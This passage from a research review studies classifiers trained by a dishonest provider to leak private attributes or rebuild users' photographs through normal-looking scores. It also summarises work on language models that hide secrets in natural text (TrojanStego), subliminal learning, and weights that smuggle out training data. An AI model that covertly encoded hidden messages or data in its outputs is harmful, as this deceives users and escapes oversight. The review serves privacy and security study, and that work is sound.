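| Attractive | 80.11% | 79.93% | −0.18 |

Accuracy fell by about half a point on average, a small loss for nine additional tasks. Each attribute has only one figure, with no spread over repeated runs, so changes of a few hundredths are not meaningful. The three hair attributes lost the most. When each attribute had its own network, a general-purpose network with more than three times as many weights did no better than the smaller one on eight of the ten attributes, which suggests that the smaller network had enough capacity for any single attribute.

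This evidence makes it plausible that a network can serve a hidden objective with little loss of accuracy on its claimed task, but it doesn't measure that loss. Each of the ten tasks had its own output, as do the tasks in Hu and colleagues' proof, whereas a hidden objective has to share the output of the claimed task. The comparison therefore shows that a network's inner layers can serve many purposes at once, but not whether two objectives conflict when they share an output. In direct experiments with private attributes, classifiers with a hidden objective were mostly about as accurate on the claimed task as standard classifiers.

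### Correlated tasks and shared features

The circle of points also shows why correlation helps. If the lines for y and s are 30 degrees apart instead of 90, the two attributes agree on 83% of the points, and the honesty and curiosity of a single line between them add up to 1.83 instead of 1.5. But a line with perfect honesty already has a curiosity of 0.83, so most of what the provider gains is information that the correct answer would have revealed anyway. The term I(y; s) in Khan's inequality represents the same effect.

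Two attributes can be independent and still depend on the same parts of an image. Malekzadeh and colleagues observed that adding a private attribute sometimes slightly improved accuracy on the claimed task. They conjecture that age, race and gender all require the network to use the whole face, so training for two of them makes it less likely to rely on accidental details of the training photographs.

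Other research gives reasons not to generalise from it. Black hair and brown hair are strongly related attributes, since nobody in the celebrity collection has both labels, yet they suffered most from joint training. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) cites a finding by Standley and colleagues that many vision tasks that seem related make each other worse. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) offers an explanation for tasks that a network learns one after another. Tasks of intermediate similarity interfere most because they need the same features in slightly different forms. Very similar tasks can use the same features in the same way, and very different tasks use separate features.

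More capacity doesn't always remove such interference. Khan trained adapters, which are small add-ons to a fixed language model, to detect twelve emotions in text. A single adapter for all twelve averaged 0.708 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate adapters for groups of similar emotions, with the same total size, averaged 0.821. Making the single adapter four times larger did not help, as it averaged 0.682. Khan's inequality concerns the best possible representation, and training evidently did not find that representation in this experiment.

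Capacity also affects whether tasks can help each other. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) shows that in linear models, tasks can transfer information to one another only if the shared part of the network has limited capacity. With enough capacity, the model can learn each task separately, so the tasks neither help nor harm each other. *ATLAS* (2025) gives a formula for the loss of language models trained on several languages. One term describes how much more capacity a model needs as the number of languages grows, and another describes whether the languages reduce or increase each other's need for data.

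No theory yet predicts how a particular pair of tasks will affect each other when a network is trained on both. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) describes the factors behind transfer through shared layers as still unknown, and notes that most hypotheses come from studies of only a dozen or so tasks. Nobody can therefore calculate in advance how much a given hidden objective will reduce a deep network's accuracy on its claimed task.

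## How much can a normal-looking answer reveal about a private attribute?

Researchers therefore have to measure how much accuracy a deep network loses on its claimed task when it also has a hidden objective. Malekzadeh and colleagues did this for more than 40 combinations of claimed task and private attribute, using two public collections of face photographs. CelebA has over 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Smiling" and "Male". UTKFace has 23,705 pictures from the internet, with labels for gender, race and age.

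They shrank every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier was a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns across an image, and the decoder was much smaller, with a few thousand weights. They ran each experiment five times and reported the average result on photographs kept out of training. As a baseline, they trained standard classifiers with the same design, then trained a decoder to recover the private attribute from their outputs.

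### A smile detector that also reveals gender

The decoder got the label "Male" right 68.20% of the time from the raw scores of a standard smile detector. This is hardly a leak, because always guessing "not male" would be about as accurate. About two-thirds of the people in the training photographs are not male, and they are the majority among both smiling and unsmiling people.

The decoder was right 97.21% of the time when given the raw scores of the honest-but-curious detector. That detector's honesty was 92.36%, compared with 92.15% for the standard one, so the hidden objective did not visibly reduce it. The table gives the results for all four private attributes that Malekzadeh and colleagues paired with smiling. The last column is the accuracy of a separate network of the same design trained openly to recognise only that attribute. The mutual information for "Male" follows from the proportions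 in the paper.

| Private attribute | Mutual information with smiling | Curiosity, standard detector | Honesty, honest-but-curious detector | Curiosity, honest-but-curious detector | Accuracy of a dedicated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MouthOpen | 0.231 bits | 79.56% | 91.84% | 93.40% | 93.42% |
| Male | 0.015 bits | 68.20% | 92.36% | 97.21% | 97.67% |
| HeavyMakeup | 0.024 bits | 60.96% | 92.12% | 88.63% | 88.89% |
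| WavyHair | 0.003 bits | 57.93% | 92.17% | 76.74% | 77.29% |

In every row, the honest-but-curious detector's curiosity is within 0.6 percentage points of the dedicated network's accuracy. The provider learned almost as much about the private attribute from the detector's two smile outputs as it would have by running a second classifier on the photograph.

Correlation with smiling explains most of what the standard detector reveals, including its high curiosity for MouthOpen, but not what the honest-but-curious detector reveals. Gender is barely correlated with smiling in these photographs, but it leaked most accurately because it is the easiest of the four attributes for a network to recognise. The honest-but-curious detector leaked 29 points more than the standard detector for Male, but only 14 points more for MouthOpen, because the correct answer already reveals much of this information.

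Wavy hair was hard to infer, and curiosity reached only 76.74%. A network dedicated to recognising it did hardly better, so the limit was in recognising the attribute rather than passing it on. A larger or better-designed network might have raised both figures, but Malekzadeh and colleagues used one design throughout to keep the comparisons fair.

"Easy" here means easy for a network, which can differ from easy for a person. The paper cites research in which networks detected patients' race from chest X-rays and CT scans, although clinical experts could barely do so. A user therefore can't judge what a score might reveal by what a person would notice in the picture.

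### Where the cost appears

The hidden objective became expensive when the smile detector released soft scores, which for two classes amount to a single number. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained the detector with three different weights on the hidden objective, with "Male" as the private attribute:

| Weight on the hidden objective | Honesty | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard detector) | 92.15% | 68.20% |
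| Low | 91.72% | 79.39% |
| Medium | 90.17% | 92.73% |
| High | 67.65% | 97.41% |

Going from low to medium weight lowered honesty by 1.6 points and raised curiosity by 13.3 points. Going from medium to high lowered honesty by another 22.5 points and raised curiosity by only 4.7. The toy model with one adjustable number follows a similar pattern. At the high weight, honesty also varied a lot across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A smile detector that is right two-thirds of the time is too inaccurate to pass for a good one, so a provider who wants to look honest has to choose a lower weight.

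At the high weight, honesty also fell for the other private attributes, to 70.75% with HeavyMakeup, 82.55% with MouthOpen and 89.27% with WavyHair. The smaller loss for MouthOpen fits the picture of the turning line, since a score that rises with an open mouth often also indicates the smile correctly. For WavyHair, the provider gained little in return for the lost honesty. The decoder was right 57.90% of the time at the low weight, the same as with a standard detector's soft scores, and 67.57% of the time at the high weight.

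A single score can carry both the claimed answer and the private attribute, and the collapse occurred because the first training method failed to find a good way to encode them together. Malekzadeh and colleagues also tried a second method, which works only for private attributes with two values. With this method and the high weight, the soft scores gave a curiosity of 96.02% for Male at an honesty of 91.60%, and 73.52% for WavyHair at 91.73%. Honesty fell by less than one point for all four attributes at every weight.

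Accuracy may also understate the harm to the claimed task. On UTKFace, the second method produced a gender classifier that was 89.71% accurate, compared with 90.23% for a standard one, while its soft scores revealed whether a person was white with 82.28% accuracy instead of 58.62%. The area under the ROC curve for gender fell further, from 0.97 to 0.94. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends on the order of all the scores, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. A customer who uses the scores to rank cases or judge confidence may therefore get worse results in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

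### More classes, more room

When the claimed task was hair colour (black, brown or blond), the medium weight gave 96.87% curiosity for Male from soft scores. Honesty was 91.98%, compared with 92.94% for a standard classifier. At the same weight, the smile detector reached only 92.73% curiosity and lost more honesty. But the third score didn't prevent honesty from collapsing to 67.63% at the high weight.

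With raw scores, the hair-colour classifier lost less than half a percentage point of honesty for any of the three private attributes. Curiosity rose from 75.86% to 97.27% for Male, from 56.12% to 91.79% for Smiling, and from 60.73% to 76.97% for Attractive, a label that is hard to predict because it depends on taste.

The UTKFace experiments varied the number of classes more systematically. In the next table, the claimed task is predicting a person's age band, and the private attribute is race in three groups (white, Asian, and everyone else). All the honest-but-curious classifiers had the low weight on the hidden objective. A standard classifier trained openly to predict race in these three groups was about 85% accurate.

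| Age bands | Honesty, standard | Curiosity, standard | Honesty, raw scores | Curiosity, raw scores | Honesty, soft scores | Curiosity, soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.03% | 52.34% | 83.22% | 80.06% | 82.88% | 63.28% |
| 3 | 81.09% | 56.37% | 81.35% | 83.42% | 80.76% | 72.90% |
| 4 | 68.59% | 58.02% | 68.59% | 84.17% | 67.45% | 74.70% |
| 5 | 62.24% | 58.69% | 62.46% | 83.79% | 61.35% | 74.57% |

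Honesty falls as the number of age bands increases from two to five because the guess gets harder, and it falls just as far for the standard classifier. Within each row, the hidden objective changes honesty by about a point at most. Curiosity from raw scores is already close to its ceiling with three age bands. Curiosity from soft scores starts much lower but gains 11 points between two and four bands, so the gap between the two kinds of score shrinks from about 17 points to 9.

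The effect is clearest when race is the claimed task and gender is the private attribute. With two race groups, soft scores and the low weight, the decoder was right 51.66% of the time in every run, no better than always guessing the more common gender. With five race groups and the same weight, it was right 88.46% of the time, and honesty was 80.46%, compared with 80.69% for the standard classifier. A network trained openly to recognise gender in this collection was about 90% accurate.

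A private attribute can also have more values than the claimed task has classes. The raw scores of a classifier for two age bands revealed race, divided into five groups, with 72.52% accuracy, compared with about 81% for a network trained openly to predict those groups. With five age bands, the accuracy of the leak rose to 78.28%. Two raw scores can easily encode one of five values, which takes at most 2.3 bits, so the two-band classifier's shortfall must come from the difficulty of learning the encoding. Its soft scores revealed race with only 53.84% accuracy, still above the 44.67% for a standard classifier.

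Age was harder to leak than race. The decoder identified the correct age band out of five 58.71% of the time from the raw scores of a five-group race classifier trained to leak age, compared with 38.13% for a standard race classifier. A dedicated age classifier was right only 62.24% of the time, so the limit was again mostly how well a network can judge age from a small photograph.

The honest-but-curious classifier was sometimes more accurate on its claimed task than the standard one, but always by less than one percentage point. When the claimed task was classifying race into four groups and the private attribute was gender, accuracy rose from 81.15% to 82.05%. But Malekzadeh and colleagues also trained standard classifiers for the same task in another series of runs and got 81.57%, so nearly half of the gain could be variation between series. The safer conclusion is that, with raw scores,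 the hidden objective did not measurably reduce accuracy on these tasks.

### Students that inherit the leak

An organisation with private photographs but no labels can train its own classifier by knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's soft scores on those photographs. The photographs never leave the organisation, so developers have used distillation to protect privacy.

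Malekzadeh and colleagues tested an honest-but-curious smile detector as the teacher. The provider had 80% of the CelebA training photographs, with labels for smiling and for the private attribute. The user had the other 20%, without labels, and trained a smaller student on the teacher's soft scores alone.

| Private attribute | Teacher's honesty | Teacher's curiosity | Student's honesty | Student's curiosity |
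|---|---|---|---|---|
| MouthOpen | 90.04% | 89.14% | 90.30% | 88.07% |
| Male | 90.17% | 92.73% | 90.20% | 91.62% |
| HeavyMakeup | 90.73% | 85.17% | 91.00% | 82.62% |
| WavyHair | 91.99% | 61.05% | 91.78% | 59.72% |

The students detected smiles as accurately as their teachers, and their curiosity was 1 to 3 points lower. The user's data had no gender labels, and the user wrote an ordinary distillation loss. But that loss rewards the student for matching the teacher's exact scores, not just its predicted classes, so the student also learns to encode gender in its scores.

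The student inherited less of the teacher's curiosity with the second training method. For Male, curiosity fell from 94.11% in the teacher to 85.71% in the student, still far above the 68.20% of a standard detector. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that the decoder, which they had tuned to the teacher, fitted the student's scores less well. They left open how the result depends on the amount of data the user has or how much the user's photographs differ from the provider's. They also didn't test students trained only on the teacher's predicted classes, which leave much less room for a second message.

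Something similar can happen in language models. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes subliminal learning, a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues. A student model picked up a teacher's behavioural traits after fine-tuning on numbers that had no apparent connection with those traits. The effect depends on how the fine-tuning is done. Subliminal learning involves a model's general behaviour rather than a private fact about one user, but in both cases the student acquires something that a person reading the training data would not see.

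### Other groups' experiments

*Neural Network Information Leakage through Hidden Learning* examines almost the same situation, in which a company supplies the network but sees only its output. Its training procedure, hidden learning, also produces two networks. The first performs the claimed task at close to the best known accuracy, and the second uses the first one's output to solve another classification task that reveals the sensitive information with "good accuracy". The paper describes the procedure as simple and efficient, which suggests that the leak doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the 2021 training methods.

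In *Covert Task Embedding*, Li, Zhang and Barni (2024) trained a network to estimate a person's age from a face and to pass on the person's gender or ethnicity with the estimate. They could reliably extract the extra information in all their experiments, and the age estimates were no less accurate. Extracting the information also required a secret key, so an outsider without the key could get a low curiosity figure for a network that leaks a great deal to its maker. Li and colleagues describe their experimental setting as simple and present the results as evidence that such an attack is feasible.

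These studies make it unlikely that the main result comes from a quirk in one laboratory's code. They don't show whether it holds for other kinds of data or attributes, because Li and colleagues also used faces and the same kinds of attribute. Gender, ethnicity and age are visible in most portraits, and networks recognise them well even at low resolution. The 2021 pictures had 4,096 pixels each, far fewer than a phone photograph.

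The training and test photographs in these experiments also came from the same collection, with similar lighting, framing and labelling. A real app would receive pictures from many cameras and many kinds of people, so both the classifier and the decoder might make more mistakes. The provider must also choose the private attribute before training and have photographs labelled with it. Malekzadeh and colleagues thought encoding several attributes at once would be harder but not impossible, and left that for later work.

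Their CelebA attributes were also fairly common, each appearing in 30% to 70% of the photographs. When an attribute is rare, even an accurate decoder can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a decoder is right 97% of the time both for people who have a certain illness and for people who don't, and one person in 100 has it. Among 10,000 users, the decoder would correctly flag 97 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 297 of the other 9,900. Only about a quarter of the people it flagged would have the illness. The provider would still know much more than before, but it couldn't be confident that any particular person it flagged was ill.

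### Speech, text and larger models

Malekzadeh and colleagues proposed several uses outside face images without testing them. An insurer's smartwatch app might return the probabilities that a customer is walking, running, sitting or sleeping, and those four scores could also indicate whether the customer's body mass index is above some value. A speech recogniser could be a larger risk because it typically computes a probability for every letter and punctuation mark at each moment of a recording, and a provider can plausibly say it needs all of them to work out the words. If the number of outputs matters as much as it did for faces, the outputs for a few seconds of speech could carry far more information about the speaker's age or gender than a smile score could.

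Text from a language model can hide even more information, since many different wordings can answer the same question. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could pass on 32-bit secrets from their context in natural-looking text with 87% accuracy when fine-tuned to do so, while remaining useful for ordinary work. The private attribute in the smile detector was worth at most 1 bit, enough to reveal a group someone belongs to, whereas 32 bits are enough to identify a particular person or convey a short code. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) extends the threat to chat models that also produce images. A user might keep a conversation private but post an image from it, and the image could carry details of the conversation to whoever altered the model.

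Findings on language models make the 2021 results about the outputs of standard models less reassuring. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model not trained to leak can refuse to state a secret from its context while other measurable properties of its output still depend on that secret. By combining several of these properties, an observer could reconstruct large secret numbers from the model's answers to prompts it accepted. The properties that revealed the number differed between a leading commercial model and a small open one. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* reports a related effect in text that contains no hint of the secret. The observer identifies the secret by using the model itself to calculate how probable the text would have been under different possible secrets.

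In these two studies, the secrets were already written in the model's context, whereas the smile detector had to infer gender from a face. The studies still make the comparison with a standard model harder, because if an ordinary language model already leaks, a successful decoder doesn't prove that anyone trained the model to help it.

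## Can the private input be rebuilt from the answer?

A provider who wants more than one attribute can try to recover the whole photograph. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) first described a classifier trained for this purpose in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*. Malekzadeh and Gündüz, who later studied the attack in more detail, credit them with it. Yang and colleagues considered online services that guess a user's age or rate the beauty of a face, and users who post their scores on social media. They wanted to know how much of the photograph someone could recover from the scores.

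In one scenario, a malicious developer trains a classifier, distributes it and later obtains its users' scores. The developer trains the classifier together with a decoder that rebuilds the input picture from the scores, so the classifier's loss also depends on how closely the rebuilt picture matches the original. In another scenario, an outsider can only query an ordinary classifier and has to train a decoder for it afterwards.

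Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network that recognised 530 people in small greyscale photographs, with one soft score for each person, and on a network that recognised handwritten digits:

| Classifier | How the decoder was trained | Accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Afterwards, on the same photographs | 78.3% | 0.1072 |
| Faces | Together with the classifier | 76.8% | 0.0085 |
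| Faces | Afterwards, with extra photographs of other people | 78.3% | 0.0083 |
| Digits | Afterwards, on the same images | 99.4% | 0.3120 |
| Digits | Together with the classifier | 99.2% | 0.0197 |

In the first two rows, adding the hidden objective cut the decoder's error by 92% and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In the third row, however, a decoder for an ordinary classifier did just as well after training on about 196,000 additional photographs of other celebrities. The ordinary scores therefore already contained enough information, but the first decoder had seen too few faces to use it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the jointly trained decoder didn't get the extra photographs.

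The baseline for digits also looks weak. If the reported error is the average squared error per pixel, as its size suggests, a plain mid-grey square would have an error of at most 0.25 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. The decoder for the ordinary digit classifier had a higher error than that.

A rebuilt picture therefore depends on the decoder's training as well as on the scores. In other tests on ordinary classifiers, a decoder trained only on other digits rebuilt 5s, 6s, 7s and 9s fairly accurately, but decoders trained on pictures of animals and vehicles did poorly. Training can also introduce errors into the rebuilt picture. When Yang and colleagues gave a decoder only the 10 or 50 highest scores for a face photographed from the side, it produced a face looking straight ahead. The side view appeared only with 100 scores.

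### Measuring how close a rebuilt image is

Malekzadeh and Gündüz published their study in 2022 and revised it in 2024. They measured the quality of reconstructions in three ways.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

At a PSNR of 20 decibels, the mean squared error is 0.01, so a typical pixel is off by about 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. Each additional 10 decibels divides the squared error by ten. PSNR compares pixels one at a time, so it doesn't measure the patterns they form together.

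The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the two images one small window at a time. For a window with average brightness μ and variance σ² in the original, μ̃ and σ̃² in the reconstruction, and covariance c between the two,

SSIM = (2μμ̃ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((μ² + μ̃² + k₁)(σ² + σ̃² + k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that keep the formula stable when a window is nearly black or uniform. The index for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. If the reconstruction of a window has the right brightness and the right pattern but only half the contrast, it scores about 0.8.

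Malekzadeh and Gündüz proposed the third measure themselves and called it reconstruction risk:

R = average of (distance of the input from the dataset mean) / (distance of the input from its reconstruction)

The distance in this formula is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much images in the collection normally vary and which pixels tend to vary together. Suppose a test set contains one ordinary photograph and one unusual one, and the decoder rebuilds both equally well:

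- ordinary photograph: 20 from the mean, 16 from its reconstruction, so 20 / 16 = 1.25
- unusual photograph: 30 from the mean, 16 from its reconstruction, so 30 / 16 = 1.88

The risk for this set is the average, about 1.56. The unusual photograph contributes more because, according to Malekzadeh and Gündüz, reconstructing it makes the person easier to identify. A decoder that ignored the scores and always returned the average image would have a risk of exactly 1.

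The Mahalanobis distance gives fine details that vary little as much weight as broad patterns of light and dark, so a blurred reconstruction can resemble the original and still score only slightly above 1 on this measure. Malekzadeh and Gündüz point out that the measure also gives the background of a portrait as much weight as the eyes.

None of the three numbers measures whether anyone could recognise the person. Malekzadeh and Gündüz judged by eye that the rebuilt images were very similar to the originals, but report no test with human viewers or a face recogniser. They also didn't measure how accurately private attributes could be read from the rebuilt images, although they expect that a provider could infer many of them. In the wider field, *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attacks that reconstruct training data and found no agreed definition of success or way to measure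 it.

### Six collections of images

Malekzadeh and Gündüz used six public image collections and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing, both in greyscale. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain colour pictures of animals and objects in 10, 100 and 200 classes, respectively. For CelebA, the classifier answered all 40 yes-or-no questions about a face at once.

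The next table gives results for raw scores, averaged over five runs, with a low and a medium weight on the hidden objective. "Honest" means a classifier trained only for its claimed task.

| Collection (number of scores) | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, low weight | SSIM, low | R, low | Accuracy, medium weight | SSIM, medium | R, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 99.54% | 99.53% | 0.92 | 1.38 | 99.52% | 0.93 | 1.39 |
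| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 94.33% | 94.58% | 0.78 | 1.24 | 94.24% | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 91.86% | 91.34% | 0.38 | 1.01 | 90.84% | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 68.13% | 67.50% | 0.47 | 1.05 | 64.57% | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 46.96% | 45.98% | 0.47 | 1.04 | 42.71% | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| CelebA (40) | 88.43% | 88.03% | 0.81 | 1.24 | 86.41% | 0.84 | 1.29 |

The paper's main claim is that a provider can approximately rebuild the input from a single inference while keeping accuracy very close to that of an honest classifier. The results on digits fully support this: accuracy stayed at 99.5%, and a typical pixel was off by about 0.08. But digits are the least private images in the study, because the correct answer already reveals the digit and the reconstruction adds only the handwriting.

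CelebA is closer to a real privacy risk. At the low weight, the classifier lost 0.4 points of accuracy, and its reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.81. High accuracy is easier to reach on this task because many of the 40 attributes are rare. Only about 2% of the people are bald, for example. Based on the frequencies listed in the paper, always giving the more common answer would be right about 80% of the time. The honest classifier is about 8 points more accurate than that, and the medium weight reduces this lead by 2 points. This comparison is rough because the training gave extra weight to the less common answers.

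For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the provider had to choose between a poor reconstruction and a visible loss of accuracy. At the low weight, reconstructions for both datasets had an SSIM of only 0.47. At the medium weight, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by 4.3 points on TinyImageNet, or about one in eleven of the correct answers on TinyImageNet. At the high weight, the SSIM for TinyImageNet rose to 0.77, but accuracy fell to 37.57%. The medium-weight losses are well above the variation between runs, so a customer who knew the accuracy of an honest classifier of the same design would notice them. Malekzadeh and Gündüz also propose a test for customers who don't know this accuracy, based on how a suspect classifier responds to a little more training.

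CIFAR-10 is the clearest exception to the main claim. Its risk was about 1.01 at every weight. Even when Malekzadeh and Gündüz removed the claimed task from the training, the risk rose only to 1.03 and the SSIM only to 0.47. The reconstructions were therefore poor because the network and decoder couldn't describe these colour pictures well with ten numbers, not because those numbers also had to serve the claimed task.

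Reconstruction was harder from soft scores than from raw scores. At the low weight on the hidden objective, SSIM fell from 0.92 to 0.68 for MNIST and from 0.47 to 0.20 for TinyImageNet. Increasing the weight raised SSIM to 0.90 for MNIST, with accuracy still at 99.6%. For TinyImageNet, it raised SSIM to 0.57 at an accuracy of 42.38%, compared with 0.69 for raw scores at nearly the same accuracy.

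The loss for TinyImageNet likely occurs because most of the 200 soft scores are very close to zero. Capacity can't explain it, since softmax removes only one score's worth of information out of 200. Yang and colleagues also found that the rescaling weakens the differences a decoder learns from.

Malekzadeh and Gündüz regard their results as a lower limit on what an attacker could do, because they used standard networks and did not search for better ones. But other conditions favoured the attacker. The decoder was trained on images from the same collection as the test images, and the faces in CelebA are cropped and aligned in a similar way. Even a perfect reconstruction would have only 1,024 pixels, a quarter as many as the photographs in the smile-detector experiments. The study covers only reconstruction from a single answer, so it doesn't show how much more a provider could recover from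 several answers about the same image.

### Why more scores and simpler pictures leak more

The effect of the number of scores is clearest in the versions trained only for reconstruction, because they didn't also have to learn a claimed task. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain similar kinds of pictures at the same size. SSIM reached 0.47 on CIFAR-10 with 10 scores, 0.82 on CIFAR-100 with 100 and 0.90 on TinyImageNet with 200. TinyImageNet also has twice as many training images as each of the other two, which may explain part of its higher SSIM.

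Malekzadeh and Gündüz also varied the number of attributes on CelebA. These are the results at the low weight:

| Attributes scored | PSNR | SSIM | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 dB | 0.51 | 1.003 |
| 5 | 14.7 dB | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 15.8 dB | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 17.4 dB | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 19.1 dB | 0.81 | 1.24 |

The provider could rebuild almost nothing beyond an average face from a single score. Raising the weight on the hidden objective lowered accuracy on the one attribute from 89.05% to 54.73%, while the risk stayed at 1.002. The earlier experiments showed that a smile detector with one output can reveal a chosen attribute very accurately, but in this study one output was far too little to rebuild a face.

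In the first row, a reconstruction with a risk of 1.003 still has an SSIM of 0.51 because aligned portraits resemble one another so closely. This makes 0.51 a better baseline than zero for judging the 0.81 reached with 40 attributes.

Malekzadeh and Gündüz consider the attack meaningful with 10 to 20 attributes, a number a real service might plausibly ask for. It is unclear how much the attack reduces accuracy. With ten attributes, accuracy at the low weight was 86.25%, while the honest ten-attribute network in their multi-task comparison averaged about 87.3%. That network had a different design, so the gap of about one point is only a rough guide. They report no accuracy for an honest network with 15 or 20 attributes.

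With the number of scores fixed at ten, the quality of the reconstruction depends on the type of image. At the medium weight, SSIM was 0.93 for digits, 0.80 for clothing and 0.41 for CIFAR-10. A digit is a few bright strokes on a black background, and digits differ mostly in a few properties such as shape, slant and thickness. A CIFAR-10 picture might show a frog or a lorry from any angle, in any colours and against any background. Ten numbers capture much less of that variety, so the decoder has less of the information it needs to rebuild the picture.

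The same relationship appears inside ordinary networks. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied nine image classifiers layer by layer. Each of these layers processes one small patch of its input at a time. They counted how many independent directions account for 98% of the variation among those patches, then divided this by the number of values the layer produces for each patch. In all nine networks, the higher the ratio, the less of the patch a decoder could recover. When the ratio was below 1, recovery was almost perfect, however deep the layer was. Adding outputs lowers the ratio, as does using simpler data, which varies in fewer directions.

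### What honest classifiers already reveal

To find out what the hidden objective contributes, researchers would have to train an equally good decoder on an honest classifier's scores. Malekzadeh and Gündüz don't report such a test. For every honest classifier, they list a PSNR and an SSIM of 0 and a risk of exactly 1, with no variation between runs. These values look like placeholders. A PSNR of 0 decibels would mean that every pixel was as wrong as possible, with black and white swapped, and even a plain grey image would score higher.

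The missing baseline matters most for CelebA. Forty correct answers about a person's hair, beard, glasses, make-up and age describe a face in some detail, so a decoder given an honest classifier's scores should also produce a closer match than the average face. Nobody knows how much of the SSIM of 0.81 comes from these answers and how much from the hidden objective.

In *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026) used an image generator trained in advance to produce realistic faces from 40 attribute scores and realistic scenes from an object classifier's 1,000 class scores. Each picture is one of many that would receive roughly the same scores, and it need not match the original pixel by pixel. The generator can supply the skin, the lighting and the shape of the nose from general patterns of faces it learned in training, so a sharp, convincing face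 is weak evidence that a decoder has recovered the actual person.

Most recent work on models that were not trained to leak data starts from internal features, which contain far more information than the final answer. In split inference, a phone runs the first part of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, rebuilt high-quality images from deep layers of CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used general-purpose image models. Their attacker knew the weights of the phone's part and had an image generator. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports accurate recovery from the lower and middle layers of the same two models, even after the researchers had disturbed the features. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Split to Share*, conclude that split inference in its usual form is fundamentally insecure.

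These results don't carry over to a list of ten scores. The version of CLIP that Lei and colleagues attacked divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers, as many as the patch contains. None of its layers outputs so few numbers that most of the picture would have to be lost.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs the input from the deepest features of ordinary classifiers without an image generator. But it is a way to study a network, and it starts with the original image and works backwards through the network stage by stage, so someone who had received only the scores couldn't use it.

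Spiridonov and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the training objective. In seven of their nine ordinary networks, the share of a layer's input that a simple decoder could recover fell from almost 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last layer they compared. When they replaced each layer with one of the same size trained only for reconstruction, more of the input could be recovered in nearly every case. The training objective therefore affects how much can be recovered, even at a fixed size. However, their figures measure how much of its own input each layer preserves, not how much of the original photograph survives to the end. The replacement layers also did not have to classify anything.

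The hidden objective probably contributes most when a classifier returns few scores. An ordinary two-class gender classifier revealed nothing measurable about race, so it is unlikely to reveal much about the rest of the face. The hidden objective may add little when a classifier returns hundreds of scores, as did the face recogniser that Yang and colleagues tested. A well-trained decoder using that recogniser's ordinary scores matched the results of joint training, so a provider with such a decoder would not have needed to tamper with the classifier.

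## Can a model carry away the data it was trained on?

A hidden objective can also target the data a model was trained on, rather than the photograph a user gives it later. Hospitals, companies and research platforms often let trained models leave but not data, because they assume that a model contains only general patterns. Federated learning, in which several organisations train one model on their own computers and share only the weights, relies on the same assumption. In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) point out that one member usually coordinates such a project, hands out the training code and collects the others' models. A dishonest coordinator could therefore hand out code that stores each member's private records in the weights.

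### Why a network has room

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much training data a model's weights can hold, as it did for scores. One of the networks that Song and colleagues used in 2017 had 460,000 weights of 32 bits each, or about 14.7 million bits. It learned to recognise objects from the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which take up 1,229 million bits. Even if its weights had stored nothing else, they could have held only 1.2% of those pictures without compression. A classifier for newsgroup posts in the same study had 2.6 million weights, or 83 million bits, and its training documents took up 176 million bits. Text compresses well, so most of those documents could fit in the weights.

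A model needs some of its bits, but it can often work without a large share of them. In *Co(ve)rtex*, Al Mamun, Zaree and colleagues (2023) removed up to 95% of the 23.5 million weights in a network that recognised handwritten digits, with almost no change in accuracy. They could still remove more than half of the weights in a network that had only 61,000. Recognising handwritten digits is easy, and a harder task would leave fewer weights unused. The weights that a task does need don't have to be very precise either. Developers often round them to 8 bits, or even 4, to make a model smaller.

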